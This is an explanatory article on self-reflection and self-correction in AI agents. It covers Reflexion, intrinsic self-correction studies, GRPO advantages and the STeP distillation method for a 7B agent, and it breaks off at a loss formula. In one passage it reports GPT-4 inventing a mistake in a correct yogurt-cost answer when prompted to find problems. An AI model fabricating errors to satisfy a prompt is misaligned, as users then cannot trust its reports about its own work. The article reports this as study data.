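# Giving small AI agents the self-reflection of models like GPT-4, and what it would mean for their reliability

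## Where the question comes from and what reflection means in an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. At each step it issues a command or calls a tool, then reads the result before choosing what to do next. Whether it completes a long task often depends on how it responds to its mistakes. Researchers use the word "reflection" for text in which an agent assesses its own earlier actions or its result, whether or not the assessment is right. Self-correction happens when reflection leads the agent to replace a wrong action or answer with a right one. Developers first produced both behaviours by prompting large commercial models. Several research groups have since tried to train small open models to do the same. Anyone can download and modify these models, and they can run on a single graphics card.

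The question in this form dates from May 2025. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called STeP and noted that the field had no clear recipe for giving an agent "self-reflective capabilities akin to proprietary models like GPT-4". The paper assumes GPT-4 has this ability. It reports GPT-4's task scores but does not measure how often GPT-4 catches its own errors. On three simulated tasks (housework, online shopping and school science experiments), GPT-4 averaged 0.547 on a scale from 0 to 1 with one worked example in its prompt. An open model with 7 billion parameters averaged a little over 0.63 after training on successful attempts at the same kinds of task. Since a small agent could already outscore GPT-4, the remark is about what an agent does once an attempt has started to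 go wrong, which is narrower than general performance.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it is now a historical point of comparison. Later studies use newer models. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its small agents with GPT-5.2, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Those models have successors too. OpenAI is already replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 under 9 November 2026.

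### Why imitation was not enough

In 2025, developers usually trained small agents by imitation. A large model attempted a few thousand tasks, the developers kept the successful attempts, and the small model learned to reproduce them. Early results were encouraging. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, trained smaller versions of Google's PaLM model on 3,000 records of questions answered correctly using Wikipedia searches. The trained 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter version.

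Chen and colleagues had two complaints about the recipe. One is that its gains level off as the data grows. In their experiments, going from about 2,800 successful examples to about 5,600 raised the average score by only about 0.01. "Plateau" describes the average better than it describes each kind of task, since the score rose from 0.541 to 0.611 on unfamiliar science tasks and fell from 0.667 to 0.652 on unfamiliar housework.

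They also complain that one mistake leads to more, until the agent is stuck in a loop of errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and can never repair a wrong one, it will finish a 20-step task without error about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Training an agent to imitate only successful attempts probably makes repair harder to learn, because the training data then leaves out most of the situations in which something has just gone wrong, and the agent gets little practice at recovering.

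Size alone does not solve this problem. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters, and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning. That category includes a frequent pattern in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. More than three years later, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), still lists infinite loops among the field's open problems.

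### Thought, action, observation

The standard format for such agents also comes from *ReAct*. At each step, the agent generates an action from its context, which holds the task and everything it has done and read so far. The environment returns an observation, which is added to the context. Yao and colleagues also let the model write thoughts. A thought has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only adds to the context from which the agent generates its next action.

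Chen and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The task is to buy a beige bath brush with a long handle for less than $40. The agent writes that it needs to find such a brush, and searches; the shop returns a list of products. It writes that it will check the first product, and clicks on it; the page offers beige and green. Then it goes wrong. It writes that it would like to see the brush in green, clicks "green", and the page shows a button to buy. In the next thought comes the reflection: this action does not match the original request. The agent clicks "beige", buys the brush and receives the full reward of 1. The complete record, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order, is a trajectory. (A larger model wrote the reflection in this one, as material for training the small agent.)

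In this format a reflection is one more thought. It cannot undo the click on "green" and can only change the text from which the model generates its next click. An agent that analyzes its error well and then buys the green brush has reflected without correcting anything. An agent that misses its mistake often already has the evidence in its context. In Arunkumar and colleagues' formal version of the loop, the agent's memory at each step combines the new observation with its previous reasoning and the feedback on its last action.

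### Three things that go by the name of reflection

Papers in this field use "reflection" for at least three activities, and an agent can be good at one and bad at another.

One kind of reflection is a note the agent writes to itself between attempts. Suppose the agent buys the green brush and gets a low score. It writes a paragraph about what went wrong, the shop resets, and the agent starts again with that paragraph in its prompt. Reflexion, a prompting method from 2023, works this way. The agent must be able to retry the task, which is possible in a simulated shop but not with a real order that has already shipped. It must also diagnose the failure correctly. Dong and colleagues see a weakness here because the model that failed also writes the critique, which will rarely contradict a tool result that is wrong but well-formed.

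Another is a correction within an attempt, as with the click on "beige". Nothing resets, so the agent has to notice the error while there is still time to act on it. The hard part is deciding when to reflect. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier systems usually started a reflection by a fixed rule, such as when the agent had repeated an action too many times or reached its step limit. By then the agent may have little room left in its context to finish the task. A repetition rule would also have missed the click on "green", which was not a repeated action. Sometimes the trigger comes from outside the agent, and Dong and colleagues concentrate on two such cases, tools that return errors and users who interrupt to object.

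Reflection can also mean that an agent judges, after finishing, whether it solved the task, without necessarily repairing anything. It can err by passing a failure as a success or by raising a false alarm over good work. For a user who has no time to check every result, an accurate verdict may be more useful than a few extra points of success rate, because it shows which results need checking. Of the three kinds of reflection, this is the closest to reliability, which means how consistently and predictably an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average.

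A good score on one of these is therefore weak evidence for the others. An agent might write useful notes after every failure but never interrupt itself halfway through an attempt. It might also correctly detect that it has failed but be unable to work out what to do about it.

### Sounding reflective and catching errors

A model can also learn to sound as if it is reflecting when it isn't. The best evidence comes from math problems, which models answer without acting in an environment. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers. During training, the model began to stop, write words like "wait", and rework its solution. Many readers thought reflection had emerged from the rewards.

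*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 competition-style maths questions to the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. This starting model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but their presence did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. A model may write "wait" more often on hard questions, which it would get wrong more often anyway, so the comparison cannot show that reflecting is useless. It does show that counting the phrases is a poor measure of skill at reflecting.

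A model can also correct itself without sounding reflective. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's training in which the model learned to correct itself in complicated ways but never adopted the "wait, wait" way of talking.

This finding is awkward for small agents, since tone is among the easiest things to copy from a larger model. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on its own written explanations and sensibly judges the training by how the agent performs in later attempts rather than by how fluent the explanations are.

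### How the training works

Nearly all the methods for small agents build on two techniques.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts. For each token (a word or part of a word), training raises the probability that the model assigns to it given the preceding text. With agent trajectories, developers normally train the model only on the thoughts and actions. Observations stay in the context, but the model does not learn to produce them because the environment provides them. When the examples come from a stronger model, researchers call that model the teacher, the smaller one the student, and the procedure distillation. A teacher can supply complete solutions, or it can step in and correct the student's own attempts, as it does in STeP.

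In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and gets a score based on how they went. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. It is 1 if the agent bought the right brush and 0 if it did not.

Most of the recent work turns such rewards into training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, needed a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops this network and compares attempts with each other. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt *i* with reward *r* gets an advantage:

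$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of attempts in the group (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on how far one update can move the model. With four attempts at the bath brush, the numbers come out like this:

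| Rewards of the four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

A success counts for more when it is the only one than when it is one of two, and the same is true of a failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, caused by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

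Two other properties matter more for reflection. The first is that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the one success in the third row is the attempt that clicked "green", reflected and switched to "beige", GRPO reinforces the wrong click as much as the reflection that corrected it. In the three failures, it discourages a good opening search along with the purchase of the wrong brush. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each step separately, but that needs another model that can judge individual steps.

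The last row is worse because when all four attempts fail, there is no difference between their rewards to learn from. The formula would divide zero by zero, so Dong and colleagues, like many others, add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. Light and colleagues stress that this wastes information, since the four trajectories may hold plenty of evidence about where the agent went wrong, and a reward for the final result contains none of that evidence.

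## GPT-4 reflecting on its own mistakes, with and without outside feedback

GPT-4's reputation for reflecting on its mistakes owes a good deal to a prompting method from the year of its release. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had language models write notes about their failed attempts and try again, and reported large gains on household tasks, factual questions and programming. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-4 usually became less accurate when it reviewed its own answers. The two findings are compatible because most of the Reflexion experiments used something other than the model's own judgment to show whether an attempt had failed, and Huang and colleagues removed that feedback.

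### How Reflexion works

Reflexion changes only the text in the agent's prompt, so the model needs no further training. One cycle has five steps:

1. An actor attempts the task. This is an ordinary agent, often in the thought, action, observation format of *ReAct*.
2. An evaluator scores the finished attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator may be a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule, a set of program tests or another language model.
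3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The reflection goes into a memory, which usually holds between one and three notes so that the prompt does not outgrow the model's context.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the notes in its prompt.

The cycle repeats until the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out.

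In one example from the paper, the agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp. It takes the mug to desk 2, wrongly writes that it has found a lamp there, and tries twice to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it will go there next time. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

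The diagnosis in this reflection is rather poor. The agent failed because it had both objects in front of it and then imagined a lamp somewhere else, not because it searched in the wrong order. The note helped by recording the lamp's location, which was still correct on the second attempt because the simulated room had reset to the same layout.

### Where the gains came from

The desk lamp comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The environment signals when a task is complete, and an attempt counted as having gone wrong if the agent repeated an action more than three times and got the same response, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted after each failure without writing notes. The restarting agent stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so the notes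 added something beyond extra attempts. However, this experiment used GPT-3, so the paper's strongest result for an agent is not evidence about GPT-4.

GPT-4 does appear in the experiments on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right. On 100 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4 with Wikipedia search rose from 39% to 51%. GPT-3.5 also gained 12 points, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gained 25. Agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed the first time, which is further evidence that the notes help. However, an agent answering a real user's question has no answer key to check between attempts.

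The 91% in the paper's abstract comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. GPT-4 wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem and ran its program against them, and its score rose from 80% to 91%. This feedback is only partly external, because the model writes the tests but does not determine the results of running them. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%, which Shinn and colleagues traced to weak tests. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. Failing the tests was a much less reliable signal than passing them, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed were correct, as were 40% on HumanEval. The method still gained 11 points on HumanEval, apparently because an agent can look at a failed test, conclude that the test is wrong and keep its program.

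The most informative experiment in the paper is a small one. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Tests, but no written reflection | 60% |
| Written reflection, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests and written reflection | 68% |

Neither tests nor reflection helped alone. With tests but no reflection, the model was shown that its program failed but did not write a better one. With reflection but no tests, it had no way to check whether its program was already right, so it kept editing and did worse than if it had left the program alone. Each difference is only four problems out of 50, which is weak evidence, but the third row is consistent with what Huang and colleagues found on larger tests a few months later.

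Reflexion also failed on WebShop, the simulated shop from which the bath brush example comes. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four rounds on 100 shopping requests because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful. They blamed the shop's search engine, which handles ambiguous requests badly and so requires more varied searches than the agent came up with. The agent did get outside feedback, since the shop returns a score, but knowing that it had failed did not help it work out what to try next.

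### Does self-correction need a large model?

The most important claim in *Reflexion* for small agents is in an appendix, where Shinn and colleagues repeated the HumanEval experiment with StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model. Its average score over eight runs was 26% both with and without Reflexion. They concluded that the ability to specify self-corrections is "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models".

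One model and one set of programming problems are weak evidence for that claim. StarChat's score could have stayed flat because it wrote bad tests, wrote empty reflections, or wrote good reflections it could not carry out, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The HotPotQA results also do not show the benefit growing with the strength of the model, since text-davinci-003, not GPT-4, gained the most. The claim is plausible for very weak models, which may lack the skill to fix a program even after the bug is pointed out. But the experiment does not show how strong a model must be to benefit, or whether training could change that threshold. Dong and colleagues have since applied Reflexion to an 8-billion-parameter model.

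### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked whether a model can correct its reasoning without outside information, which they called intrinsic self-correction. The model answers a question, receives the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers again using its review. They allowed two rounds of review.

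The tests were GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotPotQA, this time without access to Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues ran each test in two versions. In the first, as in several earlier studies, they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed an answer only if it was wrong. In the second, it reviewed everything. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

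| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

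GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotPotQA, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Its drop on GSM8K, for example, amounts to 13 questions. The direction is better supported, because without the answer key no score ended higher than it started, and GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions on each of the two larger tests.

In one of the spoiled answers, the model had to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they cost $5 for four. It correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had been mistaken about the cost of $2.50 per day and changed the total to $37.50. The instruction implied that there was a problem, and the model made one up. GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably has a similar cause. The wrong options in that test tend to look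 relevant to the question, so a model pushed to change its answer has plausible alternatives to choose from. Huang and colleagues tried other review prompts on GSM8K and still found no improvement.

The right-hand column is only partly evidence that GPT-4 can repair its mistakes, because the answer key also helps by identifying which answers need work and keeping correct answers from being reviewed. To measure the effect of that help alone, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's second and third answers on CommonSenseQA with random guesses among the options it had not yet tried. Each question has five options, so two more guesses cover half of the remaining four, which raises GPT-4's accuracy from 82% to 91%. With the same help, GPT-4's own corrections reached only 85.5%.

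Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make review look more useful than it is. An earlier study had asked a model to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, but mentioned only at the review stage that every concept must appear. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model's first attempt was better than the earlier study's revised text, and having the model review that attempt made the text worse.

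All of this concerns single answers to questions. An agent is usually in a better position because its environment responds to its actions, and an error message or an unexpected page is the kind of external feedback these models lacked. The negative result applies to steps that return no informative feedback. For example, the shop will sell either a green brush or a beige one, so the agent has to notice for itself that it has chosen the wrong colour.

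### Telling the model which answers were wrong

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, seem to contradict Huang and colleagues. They gave nine models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, a 1,000-question multiple-choice exam and found that every kind of reflection they tried improved every model's performance. However, the models reflected only on questions they had got wrong. The researchers told each model that its answer was incorrect and gave it the correct one, then blacked out the correct answer in its notes before it tried again.

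The score in this design cannot fall, because the model keeps its correct answers and gets a second chance at the rest. Even random guessing would improve it. Renze and Guven included a version in which the model is told only that it was wrong and tries again, and GPT-4's score rose from 78.6% to 82.7%. It corrected 41 of its 214 wrong answers, or 19%. A random guess would succeed 25% of the time with four options and 20% with five, and more often if it avoided the option already tried. GPT-4 therefore did no better than chance on these questions, presumably because it found them hard.

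More detailed notes helped much more. GPT-4 reached 87.6% with an explanation of its error and 92.5% with a step-by-step solution. But the model wrote those notes with the correct answer available, and Renze and Guven acknowledge that the notes indirectly leak information about it. The experiment is a fair test of whether a model can use good advice, but not of whether it can find its own mistakes.

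### When a second look pays

A little algebra brings these results together. Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability *a*. When a step is wrong, the agent detects the error with probability *d* and repairs a detected error with probability *c*. When a step is right, it raises a false alarm and spoils the step with probability *f*. The accuracy after reflection is then

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,d\,c$$

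The first term counts correct steps that survive the review, and the second counts wrong steps that the agent repairs. Reflection pays when the repairs outnumber the spoiled steps:

$$f < \frac{(1-a)\,d\,c}{a}$$

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the same relation, with detection and repair combined into a single recovery rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gets 95% of its steps right, detects half of its errors and repairs 60% of those it detects. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong, and it finds 25 and repairs 15. If it also spoils 2% of its 950 correct steps, it loses 19 and ends up with 946 correct steps, fewer than it started with. If it spoils only 0.5%, it loses about five and ends up with 960. It breaks even at about 1.6%. An agent that detects and repairs errors equally well but gets only 60% of its steps right would break even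 at 20%.

Small differences per step become large over a long task. For the earlier example of 20 independent steps that must all be right, the success rates are:

| | Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 0.950 | 36% |
| Reflection that spoils 2% of correct steps | 0.946 | 33% |
| Reflection that spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 0.960 | 44% |

Real tasks are more complicated. Errors tend to cluster, some steps don't matter, and an agent may notice a mistake only several steps later, when it is hard to undo. But a better agent still puts more correct work at risk each time it reconsiders, and has fewer errors left to find.

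GPT-4 was in this position on GSM8K, where it started at 95.5% accuracy. With the answer key, it repaired about 44% of its wrong answers. At that repair rate, spoiling about 2% of its correct answers would have cancelled the gain. Without the key, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, so it must have spoiled at least 6.8% of its correct answers, even if it repaired nothing. An answer key sets *f* to zero, so no score in the right-hand column of Huang and colleagues' results could fall. A test suite or an error message helps in the same way but less, by raising *d* and usually lowering *f*. RefGRPO, a later training method, tries to improve the agent's own verdict instead.

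### Later tests, and models that reason before answering

The models in the 2023 experiments answered more or less directly. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 began a line of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of the field, describes these models as noticing and correcting errors in that reasoning without being prompted, but it still calls prompted self-correction without feedback "notoriously unstable".

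*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that ordinary models often failed to correct errors in their own output, while reasoning models had little or none of this blind spot. Appending the single word "Wait" to the output of Qwen3-14B in its ordinary mode raised its average accuracy from 0.117 to 0.868, slightly above the 0.843 it scored in its reasoning mode. The same change raised DeepSeek-V3 from 0.567 to 0.902, close to the 0.908 of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These models evidently could correct the errors but did not start to do so unprompted. However, the test measures only recovery from errors, so it does not show how many correct answers an automatic "Wait" would spoil.

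*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding self-correction methods to reasoning models brought only marginal gains. Its explanation is that these models already have correction built in, so another check adds little. This explanation is less secure than the finding, partly because the paper counts DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* uses a version of V3 as the ordinary counterpart to R1. By the arithmetic above, high initial accuracy would also produce small gains.

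Two studies from 2026 revisit Huang and colleagues' question with newer models and show that the negative result no longer holds as a general rule. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, to review their answers without tools or labels. Average accuracy rose on every benchmark. Zhang tested 29 open models on GSM8K, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and on Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 cases: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. For an arbitrary open model and task, the chance that a second look helps is therefore not much better than even.

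Both papers count how many answers changed in each direction, which makes it possible to work out the quantities in the formula:

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic formulas | 97% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard open-ended reasoning | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 |
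| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple choice | 34% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92% | 27% | 2.5% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |

The first row shows the clearest success. In these puzzles the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and Stav and colleagues found that review removed about two thirds of the errors on average while spoiling almost no correct answers. They also had two other models rate how easily various kinds of reasoning task could be checked, and review helped more with the kinds rated easier to check. This is encouraging for agents whose instructions contain explicit conditions, such as a colour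 and a maximum price.

The two multiple-choice rows look much more like 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled more than a quarter of its correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and gained slightly overall only because it had so many wrong answers to repair. Stav and colleagues did not find that gain statistically significant. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, fits the break-even calculation closely. It repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, when it could have afforded to spoil 27. (Zhang cut off its working at 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts hit that limit, so with more room it might do better.)

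It is also unclear whether the gains justify the extra model calls that review requires. Huang and colleagues had urged researchers to compare review with using the same number of calls for independent attempts and taking a majority vote, but Stav and colleagues did not. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines the two approaches by letting the model criticise and revise each of several attempts before the vote. It still describes self-correction without feedback as difficult, as does *AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles. But both base that description on the 2023 result, so they are better evidence of what researchers still believe than of what the newest models do.

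### What a small model does with a second look

Evidence is mixed on whether small models correct themselves worse than large ones. StarChat's flat score suggests they do, but later results are less clear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate steps. It found that two weaker models, one of them GPT-3.5, corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper hypothesizes that strong models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. In other words, weak models get many easy questions wrong, and those errors are easy to fix. Their higher correction rate therefore doesn't mean they are better than strong models at correcting the same error.

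Zhang's results for small models are mixed. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, the largest gain on that test, although it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A first score of 17% on school maths is suspiciously low, and the second pass may partly have made up for a poor first prompt, the flaw that Huang and colleagues had warned about. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 81% to 72% on BoolQ. Across 11 models on BoolQ, all five review prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change lowered it more.

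A model can also fail to correct a mistake even when it doesn't have to find the mistake itself. In one version of Renze and Guven's experiment, the notes included the correct answer. GPT-4 then scored 97%, but Llama 2 7B rose only from 29.7% to 49.5%, so it still missed most of the questions it had first gotten wrong, even with the answer in its prompt. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) applies the same idea to newer small models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot fix an error when given the answer is unlikely to fix it without the answer. In those tests, longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy in both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

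One remedy is to review only the answers that need it, but a model's stated confidence does not reliably identify them. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried stopping the review whenever the model claimed a confidence above a threshold. At every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the model claimed enough confidence to stop after its first answer. Letting it write a critique and stop if it found nothing to change worked better. This added 4 points on GSM8K and 14 on harder competition problems, but none on a mixed set of reasoning questions. Zhang instead trained a separate classifier to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. With the classifier, revision raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on BoolQ from 81% to 86% instead of lowering it. But the classifier also blocked every useful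 revision by Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, leaving that model at 56% when revising every answer would have raised it to 84%.

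## STeP: copying a larger model's corrections into a 7-billion-parameter agent

Small models are weak at reviewing their own work, so STeP (Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking) has a larger model do the reviewing during training. The small agent attempts a task while the larger model checks every step. When the larger model finds a mistake, it writes a reflection and a better action as if it were the agent. The agent later trains on the record of the attempt, including these corrections. During testing, the agent has to produce such corrections without the larger model. Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on LLaMA2-7B-chat, which Meta released in 2023.

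### What plain imitation had already achieved

The baseline for STeP is training on successful expert trajectories alone. Two studies from October 2023 used this kind of training. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), from a different group than STeP, trained Llama-2-7B on 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories for HotpotQA, with Google as the search tool. The share of exactly right answers rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. With only 100 or 200 trajectories, the Llama models did not even learn the format. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 models on 1,866 trajectories from six kinds of task, mixed with ordinary conversations. The trained models made far fewer elementary errors, such as invalid actions and repetition.

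Agents trained this way also pick up some ability to recover. In one *FireAct* test, the search tool returned a random result half the time. GPT-3.5 lost almost 9 points when prompted, but only 2 after training on GPT-4's trajectories. The suggested reason is that successful trajectories already contain some useless searches and show how GPT-4 got past them. One version of the training data also included deliberate reflections, which GPT-4 wrote at the sixth and tenth rounds of long attempts, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

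An agent trained on mistakes in the ordinary way learns to make them. When Zeng and colleagues left failed attempts in the training data, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.34 overall on the training tasks instead of 1.96, on a scale where the average model scores 1. STeP uses masking to address this problem.

### The three environments and the expert data

Chen and colleagues used three text simulations:

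- **ALFWorld** is the set of household chores from the Reflexion experiments. The agent has nine kinds of action, such as opening a container or heating an object, and 30 steps. It scores 1 for finishing the chore and 0 otherwise.
- **WebShop** is the simulated shop. The agent has 10 steps, and its score depends on how well the purchase matches the requested attributes and price.
- **SciWorld** (short for ScienceWorld) covers school science experiments in a building with ten locations. The agent earns partial credit for subgoals and has between 10 and 120 steps, depending on the task.

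ALFWorld and SciWorld each have one test set of familiar tasks and another of unfamiliar tasks. In SciWorld, an agent may train on boiling water and then be tested on the unfamiliar task of boiling lead. SciWorld also lets the agent teleport between rooms, but *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) bans this to make the tasks harder. Researchers still use these environments. *STAPO* (2026), for example, trains agents on ALFWorld and WebShop.

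The expert data come mostly from ETO, an earlier method introduced in *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024). A search algorithm produced the SciWorld solutions, people supplied some of the trajectories for the other two environments, and GPT-4 generated more for WebShop. GPT-4 then wrote a thought for each action that lacked one. Many of those thoughts explain actions already known to work, so they probably contain few doubts or changes of mind.

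Chen and colleagues kept only trajectories with a perfect score, which left 3,119 for ALFWorld, 1,483 for SciWorld and 1,016 for WebShop, or 5,618 in all.

### Three stages of training

1. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA2-7B-chat on a random half of the expert trajectories, about 2,800. Without this stage the small model follows the instructions so badly that a larger model's help is of little use.
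2. The resulting agent attempts the tasks from the other half. After each step the teacher, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the task, the history, the agent's latest thought and action, and the environment's response. If the step is acceptable, the teacher writes "YES" and the agent carries on. If not, the teacher explains the error in the first person and gives one corrective action. The explanation and the action become the next step of the trajectory, the environment responds to them, and the agent continues from there.
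3. The researchers go back to the original LLaMA2-7B-chat and train it on the first half of the expert trajectories together with the corrected ones, leaving the erroneous steps out of the loss.

The researchers told the teacher in its prompt that most actions are fine and that the first search should always pass, presumably to reduce false alarms. They then kept only attempts that earned a perfect score and contained at least one correction. They also dropped attempts with more than two errors, or more than one in WebShop, because the teacher makes mistakes too. Of about 2,800 attempts, 708 remained.

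These filters limit what the student can learn. An agent stuck in a loop makes many errors in a row, so the cap removes most examples of the problem that Chen and colleagues set out to solve. The teacher also corrects each error as soon as the environment responds, so the student gets little practice noticing a mistake several steps late, when fixing it may mean undoing other work.

The third stage starts from the original model because further training can make a model forget what it has learned. Chen and colleagues tested the alternative by training the stage 1 agent further on the 708 trajectories alone. The resulting agent did better than STeP on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks (0.770 against 0.719) but worse on WebShop (0.563 against 0.618) and much worse on unfamiliar SciWorld tasks (0.550 against 0.660).

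### Leaving the wrong step out of the loss

Let *u* be the task, *t* a thought, *a* an action, and τ everything in the trajectory before the current step. *D*₁ is the half of the expert trajectories from stage 1 and *D*ᵣ the set of corrected trajectories. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_1}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(t_i, a_i \mid u, \tau_{i-1})\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_i \delta_i \log \pi(t_i, a_i \mid u, \tau_{i-1})\Big]$$

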